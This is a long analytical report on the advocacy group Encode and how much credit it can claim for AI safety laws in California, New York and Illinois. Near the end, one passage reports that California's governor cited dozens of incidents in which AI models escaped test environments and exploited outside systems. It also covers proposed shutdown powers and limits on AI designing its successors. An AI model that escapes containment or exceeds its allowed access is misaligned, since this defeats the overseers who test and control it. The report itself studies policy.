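# Encode's Record on AI Legislation: What It Achieved and How Much Credit It Can Claim

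## What Encode set out to do, and how its influence can be judged

Encode is a small American advocacy group that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in July 2020, when she was a fifteen-year-old high-school student in San Jose, California. Her first target was Proposition 25, a state ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. The Hindu reported in a later profile that Revanur objected because the news organisation ProPublica had found heavy racial bias in a similar tool that American courts were using.

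Voters rejected Proposition 25 that November. Encode Justice wrote on its older website that it had "helped defeat" the measure by a 13% margin, in coalition with other Californian groups. A four-month-old student group is unlikely to have decided a vote with such a wide margin.

### From student chapters to a staff of ten

The students continued their work after the vote. By 2023 The Hindu reported close to 900 active members in 30 countries, all in high school or college. Encode Justice itself reported about 1,000 young people and more than 50 self-governing chapters on campuses and in states and countries. The group taught workshops on AI from its own curriculum and campaigned for more than ten federal bills. It also said it had played a part in local limits on surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle. In July 2023 Revanur joined a White House round table on AI with Vice President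 Kamala Harris.

Two things then changed, and Revanur explained both in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. The first was her view of the danger. In 2020 she had feared that AI would not be good enough, and that courts and other institutions would defer to biased or unreliable systems because doing so was efficient. She now fears that society is badly underestimating what AI will be able to do. Friends had failed to argue her into this view, but using ChatGPT every day from her first year at college persuaded her. The group did not drop its old concerns at once. On its older website, it listed algorithmic bias and job losses alongside the loss of human control over AI, and called the choice between present and future harms a false one.

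Revanur's other change was to give up on the volunteers. Chapters could get many people to phone their member of Congress, but she found it "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes", and running a network of unpaid students took more effort than the results justified. She also did not think she could honestly claim to speak for people whose views on AI were so varied and so often half-formed. Encode now brings together groups that already hold a position, such as child-safety campaigners and bereaved mothers, and lets them speak for themselves. If the founder herself thinks the volunteers seldom moved politics, the older website's claims to have helped shape ordinances, federal bills and White House documents deserve less weight.

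Encode now lists ten staff, seven of them in Washington. Several came from institutions Encode works alongside. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, and Brian McGrail, a policy lawyer, previously worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research nonprofit. Seve Christian, who runs Encode's California work, worked in the state legislature for seven years and was the lead legislative staffer for SB 53, the AI law Encode most often cites as its success.

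### Its aims, and the results it claims

In 2024 Encode issued AI 2030, a call for governments worldwide to pass rules by 2030 that would protect young people's rights and livelihoods as AI develops. Encode later described a "comprehensive 22-point platform for responsible AI development", probably the same programme, and listed the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among its endorsers. The group said in those years that it believed "AI must be steered in a direction that benefits society".

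Encode's present mission is national. "We fight to make AI work for the American people," it writes on its home page, where it warns that AI could enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty and escape human control. The mission no longer mentions a deadline or students. Encode's record on its earlier call for global action is thin, because every result it now advertises is American. The present mission is too vague to judge results against, but Revanur was more specific in the interview. She called the California and New York laws "first steps" and said that their real value lay in building up state governments that could act quickly if Washington did not. She also wants a federal law stronger than any state's, with proper resources for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on AI testing and standards. Encode has some of what it wants from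 the states but does not yet have the federal law.

The home page lists eight "recent wins". The wording of each matters, because it sets how much Encode is claiming.

| Result | What it does | Encode's words for its own part |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Requires independent audits of the safety practices of companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI | "helped pass" |
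| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Requires those companies to disclose safety measures and report critical incidents within 72 hours | "helped pass" |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Requires safety disclosures and protects whistleblowers | "formally sponsored and helped pass" |
| Defeat of the moratorium (2025) | Kept Congress from stopping states enforcing their own AI laws for ten years | "built and still run the historic coalition" |
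| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Makes it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent | "helped pass" |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Changed the terms on which OpenAI became a for-profit company | "filed an amicus brief and co-led Not For Private Gain" |
| Nuclear weapons provision, defence act for fiscal 2025 | Declares that a nuclear launch must always require positive action by the President | "our provision" |
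| Senate report language on defence spending for fiscal 2026 | Directs the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to prioritise work on reliable and interpretable AI | "secured" |

"Sponsored" is the easiest of these to check, since California's legislative papers name a bill's sponsors. "Helped pass" is almost impossible to disprove, because a letter of support would be enough to make it true. "Our provision" is a much stronger claim, of authorship, which a reader could test against drafts. Encode also describes its role differently in different places. On its home page, it says it "built" the coalition against the moratorium. On its staff page, it says that Sunny Gandhi, a co-executive director, "led successful efforts" against federal preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law) and that the other co-executive director, Adam Billen, "helped defeat" the moratorium. In conversation,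 Revanur was more modest than either page, saying she was proud that Encode could "contribute" alongside allies such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group.

### Money

Encode takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. Its named funders include the Archewell Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, and The Hindu listed the Omidyar Network among its early backers. Two of its funders come from the AI safety field. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records a $250,000 grant for general support, which the institute lists among its *2024 Grants*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money on the advice of outside "recommenders", gave a larger sum. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025)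 allows a comparison of Encode's funding with that of three allies in a single year. The fund pays some money in advance, and a group keeps the advance even if it exceeds the final recommendation.

| Group | Recommended, 2025 | Paid in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | $516,000 | $234,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $285,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $289,000 | $434,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $383,000 | $520,000 |

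On these figures, Encode received about as much as the Secure AI Project, a group that works on state AI safety bills, and less than half of what the two arms of the Center for AI Safety received combined. Individual grants are a poor guide to whole budgets, though. Encode's two grants total $766,000, which would barely pay ten professionals for a year, so it must have other income.

The Future of Life Institute is much larger. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*, which repackages tax filings, puts its 2024 revenue at $21.3 million and its expenses at $17.4 million, about seventy times its grant to Encode. Much of that went to things other than lobbying, including $6.3 million in grants. According to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Americans for Responsible Innovation has had large grants from Open Philanthropy, one of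 the biggest funders of AI safety work. Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored SB 1047 with Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, campaigns on economic policy generally, so its full budget would be a poor guide to what it spent on AI bills.

Encode spends little on federal lobbying. It declared $50,000 in expenses in a July 2025 filing (U.S. Senate, 2025), and Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* counts $90,000 across three filings. Those filings leave out state capitals, where Encode did much of the work it is known for. On the other side, the super PAC Leading the Future had raised $125 million for the 2026 midterms by the time of Revanur's interview. A group as small as Encode can still matter if it spends its time on a bill that few others are watching, but it is much harder to believe that it overpowered its opponents.

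### What grantmakers have made of it

The fullest published judgement of Encode as a whole is a short entry by Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. Mowshowitz writes about AI and has served three times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He put Encode in his "high confidence" tier, meaning he knew enough to be sure it was at least a good pick for donors. He credited it with doing a lot with volunteers and very little money, including on SB 1047, and thought it had earned the right to become a professional organisation. He worried about ideological capture. In his view, youth organisations tend to drift towards left-wing causes, and Encode might end up working mostly on AI ethics instead of catastrophic risk.

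Mowshowitz says that the fund's process is "highly time constrained", that he could not seriously investigate every promising applicant and that he relied on rules of thumb. He writes that without the Center for AI Safety "the counterfactual policy world is a lot worse", but he does not make that claim for Encode, although it is the one that matters most here.

The fund's grant isn't an independent second opinion either, because $504,000 of the $516,000 came from the recommendations of a three-person track that included Mowshowitz. The other $12,000 came from the six recommenders on the main track. The small amount doesn't necessarily mean they thought poorly of Encode, since recommenders are asked what each further dollar would achieve, and a group that another track has already funded needs the next dollar less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on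 the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a simulation in which the fund had another $15 million to give away. Encode's share rose by $170,000 and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's by $840,000, so the recommenders evidently saw more room to expand the Action Fund.

Critics have also not tried to establish which laws would have come out differently without Encode. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a hostile profile, objects to the group's politics, accusing it of pushing for "governance and censorship" of AI and pointing to its left-leaning early funding. These are judgements about whether Encode deserves money or trust.

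### Why credit is hard to divide

The usual measure of a group's influence on a law is its counterfactual credit, which is the chance that the law passes with everyone involved minus the chance that it passes with everyone except that group. This measure gives odd results when several groups work together.

In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill and help its author to draft and negotiate it. If a bill has three sponsors and losing any one of them would have defeated it, each sponsor gets full credit, and the credits add up to three laws when only one was passed. If any two sponsors would have been enough, the bill would still have passed after losing any one of them, so each gets no credit, even though there would be no law without the three of them. The sponsors may have done exactly the same work in both cases, but in the second they did more than the bill needed.

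Credit can be divided so that the shares add up to the whole. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed considering every order in which the members of a group might have joined, and crediting each member according to how often its arrival tips the result. Three equal sponsors of a bill would each get a third, whether the bill needed two of them or all three. This divides credit fairly, but it is less useful to a donor who wants to know whether the law would have passed without Encode. If Encode were one of the three, its share would be the same whether the other two could have passed the bill without it or not.

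Real cases are harder to judge because nobody can observe a bill's chances of passing. If Encode raised those chances from 60% to 70%, it deserves credit for a tenth of a law, but the record will show only whether the bill passed. It is also unclear what would have happened without Encode. Calvin and McGrail might have stayed at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and lobbied for the same bills from there, and Tallinn's money might have gone to the Secure AI Project. Credit is hardest to assign for coalition work. Revanur calls it one of Encode's main measures of its counterfactual impact, but a coalition succeeds by getting many other people to act, and each of them can also claim some of the credit.

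A group can also change a law's content without affecting whether it passes. Revanur argues something like this about SB 53, saying that without Encode, California might have passed "some kind of bill", but a fundamentally different one. Such claims are easier to test because successive versions of a bill are public. For each law or campaign, then, there are three questions to ask.

1. What role is on record? Sponsorship, testimony, lobbying reports and news coverage from the time count for more than a list of wins drawn up afterwards.
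2. What text or vote can be traced to Encode? A clause that appears or survives after Encode argued for it is good evidence, provided that someone other than Encode confirms the sequence. A legislator's thanks at a signing ceremony are weak evidence, since legislators thank everyone.
3. Would allies or events have produced the result anyway? A lopsided vote, a crowd of better-funded supporters or a shift in the politics of AI all lower Encode's share. Earlier work can raise it, if a failed bill prepared the ground for a later one.

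## California: the vetoed SB 1047 and the enacted SB 53

Encode's best-documented work is in California, where it sponsored two bills on frontier models, both by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 exactly a year later.

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that sponsoring the two California bills got Encode into many of the negotiations, access that outside groups seldom get in other states. But sponsors have no vote, and Revanur said that Wiener made many of the decisions in those negotiations.

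### SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on the later bill, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and cloud companies would have had to screen customers who might be training a model of that size. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train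 it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, describe both sides of the dispute over SB 1047. Supporters thought the bill mostly made promises that AI companies had already given legally binding, and that its standard of "reasonable care" was already part of ordinary negligence law. Opponents thought the feared catastrophes were fantasies. They expected the bill to hurt small developers who build on openly released models and to intrude on national security, which is a federal responsibility.

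SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favoured the bill and drew on anonymous sources among its supporters. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favour it after Wiener accepted some of the changes the company had proposed.

The three sponsors made different contributions. The Center for AI Safety helped write the bill. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, advised xAI, and Astral Codex Ten guesses that he deserves much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. Economic Security California Action contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. Encode worked on the coalition, and Revanur says Encode won over labour unions and Hollywood actors and organised letters of support.

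The best confirmation of this comes from a critic, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy. After the veto, he complained that Encode had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. He said that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some of them dismissed it, and that they supported the bill because they disliked AI in general. Ball feared that AI safety would become one more anti-technology cause if it kept finding allies this way. Astral Codex Ten partly agreed. It read the union's letter to Newsom as support for almost any bill against AI, although a later open letter showed more interest in existential risk. Ball's complaint is good evidence that Encode could recruit supporters, but it also suggests that some of them would have backed a quite different bill.

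In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he also thought the rules could burden the state's leading AI companies. Astral Codex Ten did not believe the argument about small models, since nobody on either side had been asking for stricter rules on them, and blamed the veto on Newsom's wealthy donors in the technology industry. Newsom still wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and set up a group of experts to advise on them.

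Encode was a sponsor of SB 1047, and CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Sneha Revanur* records that Revanur testified for the bill in April and June 2024. No part of the text can be traced to Encode in the way that CalCompute can be traced to Economic Security California Action. The legislature would probably have passed the bill without Encode, given the vote margins and a poll, with wording agreed by both sides, in which Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%. The actors who backed the bill joined near the end and did not persuade the governor to sign it.

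Revanur now has doubts about the bill. She told 80,000 Hours that advocates can make things worse by being "too aggressive too soon", and that SB 1047 might have had some of that effect. She said the word "liability" alone had provoked a great deal of opposition.

### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the April 2025 version contained only CalCompute and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Encode was already a sponsor, along with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, which had replaced the Center for AI Safety as a sponsor. The committee had received no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37-0 in May.

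Newsom's experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, published their report on 17 June. The report did not endorse any bill. It recommended that the state require AI companies to disclose how they manage risk, and that it collect reports of dangerous incidents, protect whistleblowers and encourage independent evaluation. It compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking caused cancer, and argued that officials need to see what developers already know about their own products.

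Wiener then rebuilt SB 53 around the report. In a July press release, Encode AI (2025) welcomed the new provisions, which it said drew on the experts' recommendations. The Assembly privacy committee strengthened the bill further. Its earlier *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 16 July, shows that the committee's amendments added yearly third-party audits from 2030, again citing the experts. Revanur has called the audit requirement "very central to the bill originally". That is true of SB 1047, but the committee added the requirement to SB 53, where it lasted less than two months.

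The bill shrank in August and September, as amendments removed or softened much of what the summer had added.

| Provision | Summer 2025 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of large developers | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
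| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Yearly revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | Over 100 | Over 50 |

The last change made the bill stricter. San Francisco Public Press reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had asked Wiener at a hearing why the figure was as high as 100. No similar exchange links Encode to a specific clause of the bill.

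SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A company with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk and guards against it. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that the company chooses the methods but must then follow them. (Singer was a lead writer of the experts' report.) The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation for reporting dangers. It doesn't require a shutdown switch and creates no new liability for harm.

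It is hard to find out who made the late cuts. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held talks with the trade group TechNet. Wiener could not recall many details of the individual edits, and his staff said they were unable to answer questions about them. *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, a later San Francisco Public Press article, reported that a legislative committee had withheld any records of direct communication with Wiener or his staff. Encode told CalMatters at the time, in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, which would explain why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

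### Did Encode keep internal deployment in the law?

Revanur's most specific claim about SB 53 concerns the part covering internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of its models. She says that industry wanted to remove this part and that keeping it was "primarily the result of us really negotiating really hard". It matters because a company's most capable model may be one it never releases to the public.

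The provision survived in a weaker form. The July version of the bill would have made companies publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The final version requires them to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and exempts those summaries from the state's public records law. The public can still read each company's framework, which describes how the company says it manages these risks. Revanur described the result as a secure channel for lab employees to raise the alarm. That description combines two provisions, because companies submit the confidential summaries, while employees who want to report a danger can go to the Attorney General.

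Revanur's account of the opposition is credible. In a joint letter that the Assembly committee reprints, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group called the quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign adversaries might get hold of them. But Encode was not the provision's only defender. The experts' report had argued that oversight of internal testing was as critical as oversight of released products, and Anthropic's letter of support listed the confidential summaries among the bill's merits. Encode's negotiators may well have helped, but nobody outside Encode has confirmed that they made the difference, so the claim that they were "primarily" responsible rests on Revanur's word.

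### The case against giving Encode much credit

The 80,000 Hours interviewer put to Revanur the sceptic's argument that Encode's work may not have been what got SB 53 passed, since the bill was weaker than SB 1047 and people were already more worried about AI. Revanur called these fair critiques and said "this wasn't an against-all-odds victory". New reasoning models had made people in Sacramento nervous, and the experts' report had supplied the core of the bill.

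Other evidence supports the sceptic's side. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53 and that Meta called the law a step in the right direction. Anthropic even wanted future rules to require more detail about companies' tests. The bill passed the Assembly 57-7 and the Senate 29-8. The committee's list of supporters has more than fifty names, although three are different names for Encode. After the veto, Ball had suggested that advocates split SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency or whistleblower protection, and predicted that something sensible would emerge if they did. SB 53 was close to what he described.

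Encode's work on the bill is still better documented than most of its claims. The legislative papers, including the floor analysis for senators, name it as a sponsor (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). CalMatters Digital Democracy records that Adam Billen testified for the bill and told legislators he had recently brought 20 high-school and college students to the Capitol. KQED called Encode "one of the primary drivers" of a coalition of more than 20 groups that wrote to Newsom in support. KQED's report independently confirms that Encode did real work, though San Francisco Public Press called Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project the bill's lead supporter. Encode's paid lobbyist, Lea-Ann Tratten, told a columnist whose piece appeared in Jewish World Review that the group had gone from being dismissed by lawmakers to having "an equal seat at the table". The columnist also noted that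 other groups were working on the bill.

Revanur's better argument is about the earlier bill. She says that legislators learned about frontier AI from SB 1047, and that the bill built Encode's relationship with Wiener's office and got Newsom's attention, leading him to convene the experts whose report became SB 53. Public documents support the last claim, because Newsom created the group in response to the bill he was vetoing. If SB 1047 made SB 53 possible, the sponsors of SB 1047 deserve some of the credit for both. But Encode has to share that credit, above all with Wiener, who took on the industry with both bills, and also with the Center for AI Safety, which did not sponsor SB 53 and is seldom mentioned in connection with it.

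California would probably have passed some transparency law in 2025 without Encode. The governor had asked for a framework, his experts had written one, and Wiener had two other sponsors. Encode may have made the law somewhat stronger and its passage somewhat more certain. Revanur believes SB 53 was probably the strongest bill Newsom would have signed that year. If so, no sponsor could have strengthened it much, and Encode would have contributed mainly by keeping it from being weakened.

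### The OpenAI subpoena

During the final negotiations on SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home while he was having dinner with his wife. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode at its corporate address. Both subpoenas were part of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief in that case raising concerns about the change. OpenAI called the subpoenas routine litigation. Encode saw them as possible intimidation and worried that its private messages with legislators would leak, but it later said publicly that it had been reasonable for OpenAI to be concerned about collusion.

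Calvin's account drew six million views, and many people in AI heard of Encode for the first time. Revanur took the subpoena as a sign that "people in high places" were taking the group seriously. The subpoena does show that OpenAI's lawyers thought Encode worth pursuing, but Encode's brief in the lawsuit is enough to explain their interest, and the timing alone cannot prove that SB 53 was the reason. Even if it was, Encode could have annoyed OpenAI without having much effect on the bill.

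The public record offers stronger evidence that OpenAI influenced one clause of SB 53 than that Encode influenced any. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August 2025. San Francisco Public Press described the letter as proposing that companies complying with federal or international frameworks should count as complying with California's rules. The final law has a narrower version, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. The letter doesn't prove that OpenAI won this clause.

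### Newsom's turn in 2026

Early in 2026, Wiener predicted that third-party audits could return under California's next governor, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* reported. Newsom signed two laws on auditing AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, that September, before leaving office. According to Byoviral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), which relays a Politico report, both companies supported that month's safety bills.

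Later that month Newsom issued an executive order asking for proposals on stronger oversight. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists two ideas under consideration: placing independent inspectors inside frontier AI companies, and making companies develop a "kill switch" for their models, similar to the shutdown capability in SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier.

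The recommendations, released on 18 November and not yet law, went further than SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, while Newsom proposed giving the state the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that he also wanted the state to set minimum safety standards for all AI developers, require independent testing from training to deployment, and be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

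The governor's office attributed the change to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, and to companies' growing use of AI to build new AI. This explanation fits Revanur's remark in May that politics responds more to events than to good arguments. It also makes it harder to credit any advocacy group with Newsom's change of mind.

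Encode has no recorded formal role in the order. The four advisers Newsom named were Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Encode's list of recent wins also omits the California measures of 2026, though the list may predate them. SB 1047 had proposed audits and shutdown switches to Newsom in 2024, and Encode can claim some credit for that. The next test will come soon, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

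## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

Encode says it "helped pass" two more state laws on frontier models, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. In both states only legislators can sponsor bills, so Encode could not hold the formal role that brought it into the negotiations in California. As a result, there is much less documentation to check its claims against.

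### From Bores's draft to Hochul's law

The RAISE Act began with Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state Assembly who had worked for the data company Palantir and for start-ups. State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores recalled giving the top AI companies a first draft in autumn 2024 and a second that December. MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* described the draft as an attempt to revive some ideas from SB 1047 while answering criticisms of that bill.

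Bores's memo on the bill called for AI companies to write a safety plan, get an outside review of it, protect employees who raise concerns, and disclose serious incidents. Legislators removed the outside audits and the employee protections before passing the bill in June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office believed that state labour law already provided most of the employee protections. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* attributes the removal of the audits to industry opposition.

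After the legislature passes a bill, New York's governor can agree to sign it on condition that legislators then amend it. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its entire text with that of California's SB 53. She and Bores compromised, and she signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026. The version of the amendment on the New York State Senate's website repeals the text passed in June 2025 and puts a new article in its place.

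| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law | Compared with California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; large developers must assess and report the risk | Same |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | More than 50 | Same |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those spending over $100 million on computing to train a model | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same |
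| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | Closer, but California stops at $1 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Stricter than California's usual 15 days |
| Date of effect | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | A year later |

The biggest loss was the ban on releasing a model when the company's own tests showed an unreasonable risk. It went further beyond disclosure than any other part of the bill. The final law still penalises a company that breaks its published safety framework, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but the company writes the framework. Basing coverage on revenue instead of computing costs also narrowed the law. Transformer had pointed out that the June bill would cover developers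 with no revenue, probably including Safe Superintelligence, the start-up run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

New York kept or gained some provisions that California lacks. Fees on large developers will pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further reporting rules. That power could matter more than the 72-hour deadline if a future governor wants to use it.

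### The campaign against the bill

Hochul said she wanted the changes because the June bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was also under heavy industry pressure. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked her to veto the bill, and Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying on bills like it.

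The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbyists in the state that year. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Another group, the AI Alliance, spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertising from late November. Its members included Cornell and New York University as well as Meta and IBM (Field, 2025, *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*). The RAISE Act's sponsors put the opponents' total spending in the millions.

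In November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding, the super PAC Leading the Future announced that it would target Bores in his run for Congress. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. This one's backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. "They don't want there to be any regulation whatsoever," Bores replied, according to Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* (2025).

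Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Leading the Future was repeating the methods of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC with some of the same people behind it. She said about 90% of the candidates Fairshake backed in 2024 won, and argued that its methods worked because few voters care about cryptocurrency. The public already wants AI regulated, she said, and some of Leading the Future's targets had gained donations and name recognition from its attacks. Revanur is not a neutral judge of this. The result of Bores's race could not have affected the RAISE Act, because Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, before New York's congressional primaries in June.

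The opponents got much of what they wanted in the law's text, and their months of lobbying probably contributed. But no public document connects a particular payment or advertisement to a particular clause, and the campaign failed to get the veto that several of its members had asked for. Hochul also had a ready-made alternative in SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September, and a cautious governor might have chosen it even without the advertising.

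### Encode in Albany

Almost all the evidence for Encode's role in New York comes from Encode itself. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' statement on the day of signing, does not mention Encode, but it doesn't thank any other advocacy group either. Transformer's long report on the fight over the bill also omits Encode, and describes the bill's supporters mostly in general terms, as labour groups, start-ups, investors and AI experts.

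Other groups' work on the RAISE Act is better documented than Encode's. The Secure AI Project, Encode's fellow sponsor on SB 53, also backed the RAISE Act. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025) explained the bill to the public while it awaited Hochul's decision. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) published a letter in which New York parents, some of them bereaved, urged her to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. Encode also works with bereaved parents, but that doesn't show that it helped with the letter.

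No clause of the Act can be traced directly to Encode. When Revanur discussed the California and New York laws with 80,000 Hours, she named a provision that Encode had defended in SB 53 but none in the RAISE Act, and she credited Bores and Gounardes for their leadership. If Encode wanted the same things in Albany as in Sacramento, it lost two important provisions. SB 1047 contained outside audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and the final RAISE Act has neither.

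The Act would very probably have become law without Encode. Bores had written it and shown it to the companies himself, and a poll found 84% of New Yorkers in favour. By October 2025 insiders thought an outright veto unlikely. An advocate had a better chance of influencing the negotiations over the text that autumn, but there is least evidence of what Encode did then. Encode may yet do more through the law's enforcement. Revanur says the group is doing some work on whether the responsible offices in both states have enough money and expert staff.

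### Illinois brings back the audits

Illinois went further than California and New York. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, has much the same disclosure and incident-reporting requirements as their laws, and adds the independent audits that both states had dropped. Most of it takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). They must also publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

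Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, told WTTW News that the auditor checks whether a company is following its own safety framework (*Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). A company could therefore do everything it had promised, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Wisor nevertheless called the law "a huge step forward," because no outsider had previously been required to check whether the companies kept their promises.

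State Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored SB 315. Both had first backed a stricter version that also required child-protection plans for chatbots. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that Edly-Allen moved to SB 315 after learning the other parties' "red lines" in negotiations. OpenAI and Anthropic had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and took part in those discussions.

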